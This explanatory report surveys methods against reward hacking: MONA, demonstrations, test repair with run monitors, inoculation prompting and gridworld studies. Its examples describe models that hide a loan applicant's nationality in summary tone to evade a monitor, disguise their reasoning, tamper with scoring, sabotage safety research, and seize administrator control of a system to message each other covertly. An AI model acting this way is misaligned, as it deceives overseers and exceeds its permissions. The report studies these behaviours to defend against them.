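In another experiment, the model had to summarize an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English applicant with the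 same finances, it wrote of "very little disposable income". The monitor that checked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged anything. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it performed about as well as possible without that information.

Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide this. In other cases, monitors do teach models to hide things. Rogero warns that a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning can learn to disguise the reasoning and go on cheating.

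MONA doesn't help with shortcuts that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have hard-coded the expected outputs when it wrote the program. The approval must also come from judgement rather than results. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used the resulting score as the approval, the model being trained learned to pass on the nationality again.

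MONA's main drawback is that an overseer can't approve a good step without seeing why it is good. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move looked like a blunder to top players. The program would probably never have learned that move if it had been trained with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm. That advice depends on how much harm a system can do, and the accidents and attacks of 2026 weaken it.

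### Examples and priors

A designer who can't describe acceptable behaviour may still be able to show it. In imitation learning, an agent copies recorded demonstrations. A designer can also keep the task reward and add a second reward for style. With an adversarial motion prior, for instance, a network learns to distinguish recorded movements from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher style reward when the network can't tell them apart. The task reward might depend only on whether a simulated figure reaches a target, while the style reward uses recordings of people walking to shape its gait.

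The formula given earlier for training with a reference policy shows how much human examples can limit behaviour that the reward favours. Suppose people demonstrate the walk in the garden where trampling the flowers saves a step. They take the paved path 99 times in 100, and their behaviour becomes the reference. With α at 0.1, the best policy tramples the flowers 1.9% of the time. With α at 0.01, which ties the agent less closely to the examples, the best policy tramples them 88% of the time.

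Examples work well for choosing between means that earn the same reward. But if the designer gives too little weight to imitating them, the agent may depart from them for a slightly higher reward. If the designer gives imitation too much weight, the agent can't improve on its teachers. It may also copy behavior that nobody meant to teach, like the robot arms that learned to pause before moving. Prescribing a style can also reduce accuracy, just as fixing a trajectory does.

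For a language model, the usual reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with several strengths of pull toward this reference, and all four learned to cheat at most strengths. Two runs of one model differed only in the strength of the pull. Cheating was about equally common in both, but the written reasoning was less faithful to what the model did in the run with the stronger pull. Two runs are too few to be confident about the cause.

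A narrower version looks more promising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty that applies only to how the model predicts the words of the prompt and does not constrain its answers. The penalty is meant to stop training from changing how the model represents the task. On three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, the paper reports rates below 3%, with accuracy as good or better.

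### Repairing tests and environments

If incorrect programs can pass the tests, the obvious remedy is better tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models do this at scale. They turn real changes to software projects into tasks, each with tests that must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code.

This check doesn't ensure that the tests match the instruction. Some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests passed only if the output repeated a spelling mistake from the original program. The team built an AI judge that explores each project and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. On examples that people had labelled, the judge's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was above 90% for clarity but at most 81% for matching. Training on the tasks that passed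 this filter improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

The filter also showed that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. If a developer keeps the unsolved tasks because they look challenging, the model may spend much of its training on problems that can't be solved honestly.

The team also removed later changes from the projects' histories, since these could reveal the answer, and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Some shortcuts remained. On the repaired tasks, 60.0% of all training runs passed, compared with 41.5% of runs that tampered with the scoring software and 72.3% of runs that retrieved a copy of the solution. The low rate for tampering doesn't prove that it no longer helped, because models may try it mostly when they are stuck.

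The Qwen Team then added a monitor that read the whole record of each run and penalized suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to add to its list. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed without and with the monitor. A "clean" pass is one where the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes with a shortcut | All passes |
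|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 54.0 → 50.4 |

With the monitor, the model did much more honest work, but its ordinary pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so a company that tracked only that rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

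A pass also counts as clean if the model used a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The reviewer between rounds reduces this problem but can't remove it. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

Rogero describes a case in which fixing flaws one at a time failed. OpenAI models used an internal software management system to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

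### Inoculation prompting

Most methods are designed to stop an agent from learning a shortcut, whereas **inoculation prompting** is designed to limit where the agent uses any shortcut it does learn. During training, the developer adds a prompt that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

One use of inoculation prompting is to reduce cheating. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code that worked only for the given test cases, using prompts that asked for such code. In this and three other settings, the models learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included a sentence pointing to it, and almost never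 when that sentence was removed.

The other purpose is to stop cheating from spreading into worse behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which models learned about exploits from invented documents or hints in the prompt, then practised on programming tasks where those exploits worked. One exploit ended the program before any test ran and reported success. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals in other tests. Further training on ordinary conversations removed this misbehaviour from chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

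*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given a prompt that called the cheating acceptable still learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since used this method to train Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A possible explanation is that a model that cheats for reward without the prompt learns that it is the kind of system that cheats, while with the prompt, cheating is just a way of following instructions. But the prompt is present throughout training, as the coin was always at the end of the level in CoinRun, so training doesn't determine exactly what the cheating will depend on afterwards.

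Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute saw no clear benefit, and the inoculated models misbehaved most on two of the tests. They trained one small model once for each version of the prompt, and cheating led to little wider misbehaviour even without inoculation, so there was little to prevent. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, five times for each condition. Their inoculated cheaters scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

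Jose and Stastny also tried to put the permission into the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that learned to cheat without inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

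The most serious weakness of inoculation is that the model may still have the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that gave it the persona of Hitler, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a prompt, these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without the prompt did so 31% of the time. When given the training prompt again, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler close to 100% of the time. Some of them also did so when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

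The experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, and Anthropic's case is probably safer. When given the training prompt, GPT-4.1 produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own answers, as a model does in reinforcement learning, and 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the examples also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

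A user who guesses the prompt could therefore restore the behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the English sentence with an invented token, trains the token to stand for the bad behaviour, and removes it before release so that nobody can type it. After ordinary inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, typing the English description brought back misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time. After inoculation with the token, the rate was at most 8%.

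The token worked for reward hacking but not for flattery or harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the useful behaviour it should have learned. Africa and Holmes also found that an attacker with access to the weights could recover much of the bad behaviour in two of the models. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

Choosing a good prompt beforehand is also hard. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which bring out more of the bad behaviour before training usually inoculate better. But according to Anthropic's summary of their work, this relationship is noisy, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

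### Better exploration is not enough

Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether standard changes to training stop language agents from gaming a reward. They used AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017, rewritten as text. Several give the agent a visible reward and also have a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted.

In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden area. Taking this route reduces the agent's visible reward only when a supervisor is present.

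The researchers trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models scored badly on both rewards at first. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden reward lagged behind. In Boat Race, the larger models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Four changes failed to prevent this:

- giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts;
- prompts that encouraged the model to explore and to question the obvious move;
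- showing the model its last ten steps instead of two;
- a bonus for varied output, which had no effect when small and made the output incoherent when large.

Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure, because the models were good enough to find a rewarding shortcut at once and then stopped exploring. That is only part of the explanation. In Absent Supervisor, the short route earns more visible reward whenever the supervisor is away, so even a model that explored perfectly would take it. In Boat Race, a larger model that completed laps without any training earned a visible reward of 24, compared with 22 for going back and forth, so a model that found the laps would have gained little by switching to them.

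The study is therefore good evidence that better exploration doesn't fix a faulty reward. It is weaker evidence about methods that change the reward or the checks, such as MONA or the Qwen Team's monitor, because it didn't test them. The penalty on prompt predictions is a partial counterexample, since it prevented most cheating in other tasks without changing the reward.

Telling a model the goal helped somewhat. One model's hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22 when the prompt asked it to complete laps, though the other model reached 48 without that instruction. A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, Çağatan and Zhao found that the highest-scoring model had mistaken the switch for an object to collect.

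### Prohibitions, questions and permissions

An instruction can stop a model from using a particular means without retraining. Earlier results suggest that instructions work best when they name the forbidden act, but a specific rule covers only what its author foresaw, as PocketOS found. Offering a way to decline an impossible task helped only some models.

Clarifying questions suit cases where only the user knows the target. They help only if the agent detects that information is missing, and the agents tested asked far more readily about a vague target than about a dangerous action. Each question also takes up the user's time.

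Developers can also limit which files, accounts and commands an agent can use. These limits work whatever the agent has learned, but they block legitimate tasks that need anything off limits.

### What a narrower choice costs

Every constraint lets some bad means through and blocks some good ones, and tightening it usually reduces the first error but increases the second. A larger β makes the agent in the folder less willing to destroy any file, including one the user wants gone. With a smaller α, an agent finds better routes than its teachers did, but one of those routes goes over the flowers.

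How tight a constraint should be depends on how much damage a bad means could do, and so does the decision to ask or guess. A developer might reasonably accept slower and less inventive work from a tightly constrained agent on a live server.

Better information can sometimes reduce both errors. A test that checks what the user asked for blocks more fake solutions and fewer genuine ones, whereas a stricter test of the wrong thing may block only genuine ones. Developers therefore have reason to repair the tests first where they can, and to use broader constraints for what the tests can't measure.

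| Method | Gap it addresses | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalties | The goal leaves out things that matter | Clear in worked examples, tested mainly in small simulations | Blocks wanted irreversible changes, and depends on the baseline |
| MONA | A poor step now makes later reward easier to earn | Prevented such plans in three simple settings | Misses one-step shortcuts and good plans that the overseer can't follow |
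| Demonstrations and priors | The designer can show a style but not describe it | Good at settling ties, weak against a reward that favours the shortcut | Copies accidental habits and can limit improvement |
| Test repair and monitoring | Bad work passes the checks | Shortcut passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% on average in the Qwen Team's tests | Needs constant updating and counts unknown shortcuts as clean |
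| Inoculation prompting | Cheating in training spreads to other behaviour | Large benefit in two studies, none clear in a third | Can leave the behaviour in place for a prompt to restore |
| Prohibitions | The user or developer can name the unwanted act | Specific ones work better than general ones | Covers only what the author foresaw |
| Clarifying questions | Only the user knows the target or scope | Agents ask about vague targets but seldom about danger | Takes the user's time |

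The methods can compensate for one another's weaknesses. MONA doesn't prevent one-step shortcuts such as hard-coded outputs, but better tests can catch them. Inoculation is supposed to confine shortcuts to training, and a monitor can check whether the model still uses them afterward. But combining the methods gives a developer more settings to choose, and a model can still satisfy several proxies at once without doing what anyone wanted.
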